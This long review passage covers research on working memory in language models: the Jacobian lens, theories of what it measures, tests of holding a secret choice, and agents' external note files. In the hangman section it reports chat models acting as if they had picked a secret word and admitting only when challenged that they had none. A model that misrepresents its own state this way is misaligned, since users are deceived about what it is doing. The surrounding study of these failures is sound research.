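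The team also found that after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and soon afterward "song" or "poem". Anthropic hadn't reported this. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns, verse and wordplay less often. The J-space may therefore represent unresolved questions as well as results. The evidence is preliminary, since the team used only two prompts for each kind of text, and simply removing the tokens had little effect.

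### Smaller models

Others have tried the J-lens on much smaller models, mostly without testing whether the concepts it finds affect the answer. *J-Space* (2026) applies it to Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 of the model's 34 layers and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports success on all six of its reading tests with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. In a French sentence about the season after summer, the fitted lens ranks "season" and "summer" near the top at layers where the logit lens doesn't rank them in the top 999 tokens.

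*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compares how well the two lenses recover the model's most likely next token from its earlier layers. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and in 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter version. Computing the J-lens from five times as many sequences didn't help.

Recovering the next token is a poor test of the J-lens, which averages over what the model may say now or later, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one, which is closer to its purpose. These results suggest that the method doesn't work equally well on every model. They have little bearing on whether the J-space is a memory, because the tests didn't involve hidden intermediate results.

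### Two theories of what the lens measures

Two groups have tried to explain mathematically why an average over so many texts picks out meaningful concepts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the J-lens to ordinary linear regression. Let h be an internal state and f(h) the average final-layer vector at the same and later positions. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions, then

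E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The left-hand side is the average slope, which the J-lens uses. The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. In one dimension, this slope is the covariance divided by the variance, as when fitting a line to a scatter plot. The J-lens would then show the best linear guess at the model's future output.

The two sides can differ widely for other distributions. Suppose f(h) = h³ and h is always close to −1 or 1. The curve's slope is about 3 at both places, but the best-fit line has a slope of about 1. With a standard Gaussian, the curve's average slope and the line's slope are both exactly 3. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors in Qwen3-8B and found them largest in the early layers, shrinking toward the output. They think this explains why the J-lens is hard to read in early layers.

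In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian assumption. A few numbers in a transformer's internal states are typically many times larger than the rest, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. Yan and colleagues allow for such deviations, so the dispute is about how good the approximation is. Nanda's comparison with the tuned lens gives another reason for doubt. He describes the tuned lens as a kind of regression, which also picks up ideas the model will only compute later. The J-lens finds intermediate steps that the tuned lens misses, so it can't simply be doing the same thing.

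Ostrow and colleagues start from a small change to an internal state in some direction v, and consider the responses in the final layer at various later positions and in various texts. The strength of the J-lens in that direction is then exactly

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the response. It is large if the change grows as it passes through the layers and persists over many positions. The factor ρ_τ measures how well the responses agree across positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across texts. Both range from 0 to 1. The table shows an invented example with two later positions in each of two texts.

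| Responses in text 1 | Responses in text 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Strength in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the second row the effect reverses from one position to the next, and in the third it reverses between texts. The average size of the response is still 3 in both cases, but the effects mostly cancel when the lens averages them. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and texts.

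To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of states, which the model sees only occasionally. To predict well, the model has to estimate the variables between observations. The researchers gave the three variables different settings so that the theory would predict the order in which the J-lens should rank them.

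| Factor | What differed between the variables | Ranking in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Size (a) | A chance of 80%, 90% or 95% of carrying on undisturbed at each step | As predicted in every run |
| Steadiness (ρ_τ) | Moving 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight | As predicted in every run in one layer, and in all but one run in the other |
| Agreement between contexts (ρ_c) | The observed state was reversed never, one time in eight or half the time | As predicted, but with more noise |

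This supports the theory well in networks where the researchers know what the model should represent, but the theory hasn't been tested in the same way on a large language model.

The theory explains some of Anthropic's results without invoking a workspace. A direction can have large, steady effects while explaining very little of the variance in the model's activity, so the J-space's small share of the variance is unsurprising. The lens favours content that stays the same from word to word, as the topic does when Claude concentrates on citrus fruits while copying a sentence. The lens also averages over contexts, which explains why it finds concepts that Claude can put into words in many situations.

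The same preferences could make the lens overlook part of a working memory. A carry in a multiplication or a running score may matter for only a few tokens, and its effect depends heavily on the task. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that emphasise fast-changing information, which might help find such contents. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence that the lens averages. Some of these pairs involve the same or neighbouring positions, but others start from a few positions that affect many later ones. Those few positions may be worth examining, because a position that stored an intermediate result would have such an influence. The strength of the influence alone can't show what the position contains.

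Ostrow and colleagues offer a theory of why the lens finds certain directions. The theory doesn't refute the claim that the J-space works as a memory, and they take no position on whether it is a global workspace. The evidence on whether Claude uses those directions for intermediate results comes from the swap experiments.

### Is the result built into the method?

Erik Hoel, a critic of current theories of consciousness, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that Anthropic built its conclusion into its method. The J-lens selects states by their effect on what Claude will say, so it is unsurprising that Claude can report them. Hoel thinks that reasoning and flexible use also come naturally with reportability. He also offers plainer descriptions of the other findings. Apparent ignition, for example, may only be the model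 settling on one reading of an ambiguous prompt, and the J-space as a whole may be a gradual conversion of internal processing into output.

Hoel's objection is strong against the naming experiments, and *J-Space* likewise calls the link with verbal reports unsurprising in itself. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about the J-space's wide influence within the network, since a method that selects directions for their effects on the output should find influential ones. Hoel mainly disputes the inference to consciousness, and he can do so while accepting that the J-space carries intermediate results.

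The objection is much weaker against the claim of working memory. If the J-space were only a conversion into output, swapping "Spanish" for "French" should have disturbed the Spanish text Claude was writing, but it changed only Claude's answers about the language. In the longer calculation, inserting the same number at two different steps led to two different answers, so Claude was calculating with the number before it answered. Anthropic also estimated vectors for the intermediate numbers without the J-lens, from average differences in activity. Nanda notes that these vectors worked in the same bands of layers, a result that the selection built into the lens can't explain.

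Another objection is that any model trained to predict text would develop such representations. Nanda's reasoning suggests this, and Anthropic found the J-space in a model trained only to predict text. If so, the J-space is not specific to Claude, and calling it a step toward consciousness would need further argument. But arising in every capable model would not stop it from being a memory, and it would also be a clear case of training producing a use of the architecture that nobody specified.

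Izak Tait reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, preferring the more modest name "working memory" because the J-space holds information while the layers process it. The name fits the best examples in Claude, though most of them show a result passing between layers within a single forward pass. There is much less evidence that Claude holds a result from one position to another, and researchers outside Anthropic have not yet reproduced the arithmetic and two-step swaps.

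## Tests of holding something in mind that models fail

In twenty questions, the person who answers chooses an object at the start and must keep it in mind over many exchanges, whereas the swaps in Claude mostly concern a single forward pass. Language models are bad at keeping such a choice in mind, even though they beat people on most of the tests psychologists use to measure working memory.

### Tests in which the model can look back

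In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one n places earlier. With n = 2 and the letters K, R, K, T, only the third letter is a match. According to *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), Gong and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do about as well as people on this task, and Zhang and colleagues then looked for prompts that would improve the scores. A low score can also mean that a model misunderstood the instructions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) investigated this possibility with the same task.

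De Langis and colleagues ran a wider set of standard tests on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used thirty versions of the prompts because small changes in wording can affect the scores. The human figures in the table are rough estimates from published studies.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (typical limit: 7 digits) |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% (typical limit: 5 digits) |
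| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models far outperform people when they only have to repeat digits. Their advantage shrinks when they also have to process something, and most score below people on the n-back task, which requires constant updating. Versions that reason in writing did not do consistently better on the two span tests the researchers repeated with them, one using reversed digits and the other using words with sentences. Some repeated the same reasoning until they lost the answer.

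These tests measure something different in people and in models, because a person has to remember digits heard only once, while a model can copy them one by one from its context. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the n-back studies. Copying digits also isn't working memory in the functional sense, which requires the model to work something out.

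A card-sorting test comes closer to this because the text never states the current rule. The player has to discover from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. When de Langis and colleagues gave the six models instructions like those for people, the models sorted 12–32% of the cards correctly, while people get about 77% right. Even with a suitable strategy spelled out, the best model reached 52%. But a model can work out the rule again on every turn from the feedback in the context, so this test doesn't isolate memory either.

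### Confusion by outdated values

Information in a text can be hard to use when the text also contains older versions of it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long lists that repeatedly update the value of each category. For example, "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, and finally seascape, with updates to other categories in between. The model must name the latest value of every category. Psychologists call the effect of earlier material on later recall proactive interference, and people with a larger working memory tend to resist it better.

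Wang and Sun used 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each. They tested open models from 0.6 billion parameters up to DeepSeek V3, and models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 40 updates as between 40 and 400. Larger models lost accuracy more slowly, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the last one. As updates increased, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the list, and eventually many had never appeared in it.

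Instructions to forget the earlier values helped very little, and the errors then clustered around the position of the instruction. Inserting an invented exchange in which the assistant had already answered the question for the earlier part of the list worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. Written reasoning improved accuracy in only one of four pairs of models.

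The attention formula suggests why outdated values might do so much harm. Suppose an attention head scores the latest entry for "visual art" higher than each older one by a margin Δ. If the category has n entries, and the head ignores everything else, the latest entry receives the weight

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 3, the weight is 91% for 3 entries, 50% for 21 and 5% for 400. In the middle of its range, the weight falls almost linearly with log n. This is a simplified account of one attention head, and a real model can combine many.

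It also leaves one of Wang and Sun's results unexplained. They kept the list the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but right less than 5% of the time with all 46, although "visual art" had just as many outdated entries in both cases. Wang and Sun infer that the categories compete for a limited capacity, much as in human working memory. But the prompt names the required categories before the list begins, so picking out the relevant entries while reading may also be easier with only two categories.

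In either case, the failure is one of retrieval, because the answer is in the text and the model doesn't pick it out. The finding may also be partly out of date, since Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025 and newer models handled replaced values well in the later benchmark study of state tracking.

### Thinking of a number

Huang and colleagues designed three tests in which the text never contains the information the model needs. In the simplest, the user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. The researchers themselves wrote the model's reply, which says that it has thought of a number. They then asked whether the number was 1, in 200 separate runs from that same point, and did the same for each of the other numbers.

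Let pᵢ be the share of "yes" answers for the number i. A player who has chosen a number and answers honestly would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions. If the player picks 7 in 30% of games and 3 in 20%, then p₇ is 0.3 and p₃ is 0.2. Since there is one number in every game, the shares must satisfy

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

The table gives the sums for the 17 models.

| Model | Sum |
|---|---|
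| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, o4-mini, o1-mini and QwQ-32B | 0.005–0.045 |
| Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 | 0 |

A sum of 0 means the model answered no to every number from 1 to 10, which can't be right if it had chosen one. These models were probably estimating whether a guess is likely to be right, and a guess at one of ten numbers is usually wrong. When models answered yes, they strongly favoured 7, as people do when asked to pick a number.

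A sum close to 1 doesn't show that a model had chosen a number, because saying yes to each number one time in ten would give the same result. GPT-4o's sum of 1.085 was apparently a coincidence of this kind. The sum should be 1 whatever the range, but when Huang and colleagues changed the range, it was 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 2.03 for numbers up to 9, and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

### An imagined object and a mathematical trick

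The second test is a version of twenty questions. The model must imagine an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. It fails as soon as its answers contradict each other. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 games without a contradiction.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had no object in mind and only tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. A control test weakens this conclusion. When every question stated which object the model was thinking of, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games, compared with 173 before. When it was also given the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on, the number fell only to 145. Most of the failures therefore can't come from forgetting the object. GPT-4o evidently makes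 some wrong comparisons even when it knows what to compare, and one such mistake in 250 questions is enough to produce a contradiction.

The third test is a mathematical trick that always ends with two matching numbers. The table shows one way it can go.

| Instruction | Numbers after this step |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 3 8 5 1 |
| Repeat them in the same order | 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 |
| Move the first two to the end | 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8 |
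| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 |
| Set the first number, 8, aside | 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 |
| Put the first two somewhere in the middle | 1 5 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Remove the first number | 5 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 5 3 1 3 8 5 |
| Remove the second number and move the first to the end, five times | 8 |

The repetition puts identical numbers four places apart, so after the first three have moved into the middle, the first and last numbers match. The first number is set aside, and the remaining steps ensure that the last one remains. At the end, the model has to give both numbers.

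Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B gave matching numbers in 26% of 150 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 13%. The other models that gave answers scored below 6%. GPT-4.1 mostly refused, replying that it had not been given any numbers. Even the low scores may overstate how often the models held something in mind, since a model could pass by answering "7 and 7".

With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 97% of trials, but o4-mini in only 36%. The researchers had written all the earlier replies, such as "I've got 4 numbers", so the models could not reason until the final question. They could then choose four numbers, do all the steps in writing, and report the result, so their successes don't show that a model can hold numbers from one turn to the next.

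### Whether the model ever made a choice

Models may fail these tests because they never chose anything, rather than because they forgot their choice. In the number test, every run starts from the same text, and the text determines the model's internal state. Chance enters only when the software picks a token of the answer. If the model had settled on a number while reading the request, it would have been the same number in all 2,000 runs, and the model would have passed. For example, a model that always settled on 7 would have p₇ = 1 and a sum of 1.

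In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar argument and tests it on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked for the choice afterward, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also let each model pick an option at random and added the pick to the text, and later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

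The argument rules out a choice that differs from run to run, but the model might still settle on the same option every time. In that case, its later answers should have agreed with each other. If the model did favour one option internally, it evidently didn't use that preference when it answered.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and then answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, DeepSeek-V3.1's on 38% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on every turn. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the model's choice was not written in its context, and almost none when it was. The answers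 can therefore drift without any belief changing, because each new question changes the text from which the model produces its answer.

A lack of storage can't explain the failures, since DeepSeek V3 can store an atomic number at a row of dots and use it a few positions later. Claude can also hold a concept such as citrus fruits in its J-space when told to. But the question determines the atomic number and the prompt names the concept, while nothing in a request to think of a number determines which one.

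### The lack of practice

One reply is that nobody trained these models to play such games. For models that learn from text, the problem may go deeper, because predicting text rewards leaving the choice open. Suppose the training data contains many games in which people think of a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and reveal it at the end. A model that gives each number a probability of 10% has an average prediction error of

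−ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3

A model that privately commits to one number might give it 91% and each of the others 1%. Its average error is

0.1 × (−ln 0.91) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 4.2

The committed model does much worse, because the number it commits to usually differs from the person's. Later training with rewards could favour commitment, but only if some of the training tasks require it.

Luo and colleagues tried to teach Qwen-2.5-14B to hold a secret number in mind by fine-tuning it with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the number moved away from those it gave when first asked. The share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%, though it still changed at least once in 95% of games. Training can make the answers steadier, but the model may not have learned to remember a choice, since a fixed preference for certain options would have the same effect.

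### Secrets in the model's written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can choose a secret word in its reasoning, hidden from the other player. The chat products of late 2025 usually deleted this reasoning after each reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, saw the effect of this when they informally tested Gemini 3 as the host of a word-guessing game. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model first chose "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, it said no, this time reasoning from the word "JUNGLE". ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 also acted as if they had chosen a word, and admitted only when challenged that they had no fixed word.

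Baldelli and colleagues prove that a model can't host a game of hangman properly if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the player has uncovered _ A _ E, which fits both "game" and "lake", and asks for an M. The model should say yes if the secret word is "game" and no if it is "lake". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in each and can't reliably be right in both.

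The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model could be consistent by working out the same word from the opening message on every turn, but its choice would be predictable. The proof still applies to a model with a cache, because the same text always produces the same cache.

To measure consistency, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and asked for the secret. In separate copies of the conversation, they took five words that fitted the clues and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The researchers tested two sizes each of the open reasoning models GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per condition. They repeated the test with a model playing a patient who has a secret illness.

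| Model | Word game, reasoning deleted | Word game, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning deleted | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The models usually stayed consistent in the word game once they could reread their choice. Qwen3 32B hardly improved in the illness game, where it strongly tended to reveal the illness.

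Keeping a model's written reasoning doesn't always help. In Luo and colleagues' number game, the versions of Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 that reason in writing changed their answers more often than the versions that don't, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answers less often when it reasoned in writing. It is also uncertain how the newest commercial models would do, because none of these studies covers the closed flagship models released in 2026. Shkolnikov tested more recent models than the others did, but only open ones.

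## Notes that models keep outside themselves

Models that host a word game are far more consistent when they can reread the word they chose. Tasks that last for hours or days raise the same problem, because a model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. GPT-5's window, for example, holds 272,000 tokens. When Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red in early 2025, it took 16,884 actions in about three days and received a screenshot after each button press. The project's creator, David Hershey, explains in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) that this is far too much to fit in Claude's context window.

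Developers use the word "agent" for a model that works in such a loop, acting and then reading the result. The interface they use to access Claude keeps no history between turns, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), so their software has to send everything the model needs each time. Once the history outgrows the context window, developers have to cut something.

### What the model loses when developers cut the text

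The mildest method is to delete old results, such as the text of a web page, while keeping the record that the agent opened the page. Anthropic uses this for results that the agent can fetch again. Compaction goes further and replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) points out that compaction works only if the model can safely forget some early details. For example, if Claude summarises its search of a cave as "no exit in the basement", it can't tell later which walls it tried.

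Repeated summaries make this worse, because a detail has to survive every one of them. Claude wrote a summary after every 30 actions, or about 560 in those three days. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance of its surviving 100 summaries would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and after 560 it would be only about 0.4%. A note in a file doesn't have to be copied from one summary to the next. The model writes it once and can reread it whenever it needs to.

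Developers can also clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handoff file. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the window's limit, even with compaction. The fresh agent doesn't have this problem, but it has only the file's record of the earlier work.

How much information compaction loses also depends on the model that writes the summary. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models are probably better at searching too, so better summaries may explain only part of the difference.

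### Claude's notes on Pokémon

Hershey began the Pokémon project on the side in June 2024. By March 2025, his software gave Claude a short prompt and three tools, which let it press buttons, pick a place on the screen to walk to, and edit a "knowledge base" of notes that stayed in the prompt permanently. Each button press returned a screenshot and a few facts from the game's data, such as the current location. Hershey added the knowledge base because he expected the summaries to become bloated if they had to keep everything.

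| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Having a knowledge base and a tool to edit it | Hershey |
| Keeping the knowledge base in the prompt | Hershey |
| Writing a summary after every 30 actions | Hershey |
| When to add or change a note | Claude |
| What to record | Claude |
| How to divide the notes into sections | Claude |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model becomes skilled at keeping "memory files" when developers give it access to local files. Its example was a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 wrote while playing Pokémon. The guide included advice to try the opposite approach when stuck and to change the vertical coordinate when horizontal movement fails. Opus 4 wrote this advice itself, but it didn't invent the practice of keeping notes, since the developers had provided for that.

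In the talk *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey describes a case that fits the functional definition of working memory. Opus 4 found out that it had to catch ten species of Pokémon to obtain an ability called Flash. It spent about 24 hours catching them, went back for Flash, and continued to the tunnel that required it. This took about 100 million tokens, so Opus 4 must have kept the plan in its notes, its summaries or both, though Hershey doesn't say which. He also expected Opus 4 to get stuck in an earlier cave for about as long as its predecessor, because it was hardly better at reading the screen.

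Later models wrote more useful notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, which mostly recorded what characters in the game had said. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges, which mark progress through the game, and had 10 files sorted into directories. One file contained lessons from Opus 4.6's own failures, such as how to beat a particular opponent before it could put Claude's Pokémon to sleep.

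This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because a better model may write better notes and also play better. The software changed as well. According to a discussion of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, earlier versions had a second Claude that reviewed the player's actions, as well as limits on the memory files to prevent mistakes. The developers later removed both, and nobody knows how well older models would play with the newer software.

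### The same model with and without notes

A fairer comparison uses the same model with and without a memory folder. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 60.4% without the folder and 67.2% with it. In this test, an agent answers difficult research questions from a fixed collection of documents. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the gain is modest and plausible.

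Anthropic introduced the memory folder as a product feature with Sonnet 4.5. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that combining this memory tool with automatic deletion of stale results improved performance on an internal Anthropic search test by 39%, compared with 29% for deletion alone. Adding the notes to deletion therefore improved performance by only about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gives no absolute scores, so outsiders can't judge how large either gain was in practice.

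In a result from June 2026, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play the card game Slay the Spire with and without persistent files. The files helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped Opus 4.8. Without the underlying scores, we can't tell whether Fable 5 gained a lot or Opus 4.8 gained almost nothing.

Another group built an agent with several kinds of memory for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the agent moved up one difficulty level after each win. It reached levels 6 to 8 when it could update its memory between games, and stalled at levels 2 to 4 when it couldn't. Memories of past games made no difference at the lowest level. The effect of updating memory is larger than the effect in the search tests, but the agent was carrying lessons from one game to the next, which is closer to long-term memory than to working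 memory.

### Long inputs as data

Notes help when an agent's own history gets too long. Zhang and colleagues address a related problem, inputs that are too long or too dense to handle in one reading. In their recursive language model, the software stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The model is given only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code to search the text, cut it up, and call a language model on the pieces. The code stores the results in further variables, and the main model receives only a shortened printout. When the main model sets a variable called "Final", the software returns its value as the answer.

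Suppose the input contains 1,000 questions from different people, and the task is to list every pair of people who both asked about a place. That makes 499,500 possible pairs. The code can have a language model label each question, store the 1,000 labels, and then form the pairs with an ordinary loop. The labels are intermediate results that the system works out and uses later, but it holds them in a variable outside the network.

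Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column. That column gives an F1 score, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | Counting labelled entries (131,000) | Listing pairs (32,000) |
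|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input as a variable, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input as a variable, with calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 can't read the research documents at all because they far exceed its context window. Length alone doesn't explain why it scores almost zero on the pairs task, which would fit in that window eight times. Nearly every entry in that task affects the answer, so a summary that drops entries can't help.

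The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because Zhang and colleagues had the much weaker GPT-5-nano write the summaries to save money. But Qwen3-Coder, an open model, wrote its own summaries and still scored only 0.3 on the pairs task with compaction, compared with 23.1 as a recursive model.

Moving the input out of the prompt accounts for much of the benefit. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 in both cases, answered 12% of the questions about code when the material was in its prompt and 62% when it was in a file.

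The method doesn't help on every kind of problem. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score on LongCoT-mini, a test of long chains of dependent problems, from 38.7% to 50.6%. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints on how to divide up the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

The models that handle the pieces can also be recursive, dividing up their own input. With three such levels, GPT-5's score on pairs rose to 76.0, but Qwen3-Coder did no better than with one, partly because its frequent programming errors spread to the lower levels. Wang (2026) reproduced the method with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. One level improved accuracy on complex reasoning but lowered it on simple retrieval. A second level made results worse and could greatly increase the running time,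 in one case from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

### Wrong notes, unread notes and clutter

A note saves the model from working something out again, so an error in it can persist. In one of its Pokémon notes, Opus 4.6 recorded a basement wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along a stretch of 20 squares. Nothing suggests that this was wrong, but if it had been, Claude would have had little reason to test the wall again. Earlier versions of Claude did draw false conclusions while playing. When the cursor on the name-entry screen jumped from one edge to the other, Claude decided that the game had a bug.

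There is little direct evidence on how much harm wrong notes do. In the closest test, the Slay the Spire 2 researchers gave two other models the notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had built up in its own games, without letting them change the notes. Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose by 84.5%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell by 18.1%. The notes may have contained errors, or DeepSeek may have been unable to apply advice that suited Gemini's way of playing.

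Notes can also contain things the model didn't learn during the task. In a hobbyist's test on Pokémon FireRed, Fable 5 wrote down an item called "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributed this to walkthroughs in the model's training data and switched to a fan-made game the model was unlikely to know. Such recalled knowledge can be useful, but it isn't working memory, and it could mislead a model if the game has been modified.

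Even a correct note is useless if the model doesn't read it. Hershey's early system largely avoided this problem by keeping the whole knowledge base in the prompt, but this uses up part of the context window. Summify's automatic summary of another interview with him gives a limit of 8,000 tokens. A folder can hold much more, but it helps only if the model opens the right file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists such a failure among Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers. The model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

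Clutter makes the right note harder to find. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31 files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and one of them called the difference between two species "crucial for future encounters". To prevent this, Anthropic's memory tool now automatically adds an instruction for Claude to keep the folder "up-to-date, coherent and organized" and to create new files only when necessary. A tidy folder is therefore partly the result of the instruction and doesn't show that the model would organise its notes without being told.

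### How notes differ from storage inside the network

People can read a note directly, but they need a tool such as the J-lens to read a concept inside Claude, and the tool may miss it. They can also test whether the model uses a note by changing one line and watching what the model does next. Most published comparisons add or remove the whole memory, so they show that notes help but not which ones.

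A file also outlasts the forward pass and the conversation, and the model can correct it, which it can't do with an entry in the key-value cache. If the model replaces each value in the file when it changes, it avoids the buildup of outdated values that confused the models in Wang and Sun's tests. But to use the file, the model has to read it back into its context, where the network processes it like any other text.

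Developers largely set up this storage for the models. The memory tool provides commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files, and developers choose where to store them. Anthropic built it from two general-purpose tools, a command line and a text editor. A model with only those two tools could in principle start keeping notes without being asked, which would be a stronger case of improvisation. In the Pokémon project, Claude chose what to write in a store that Hershey had already set up.
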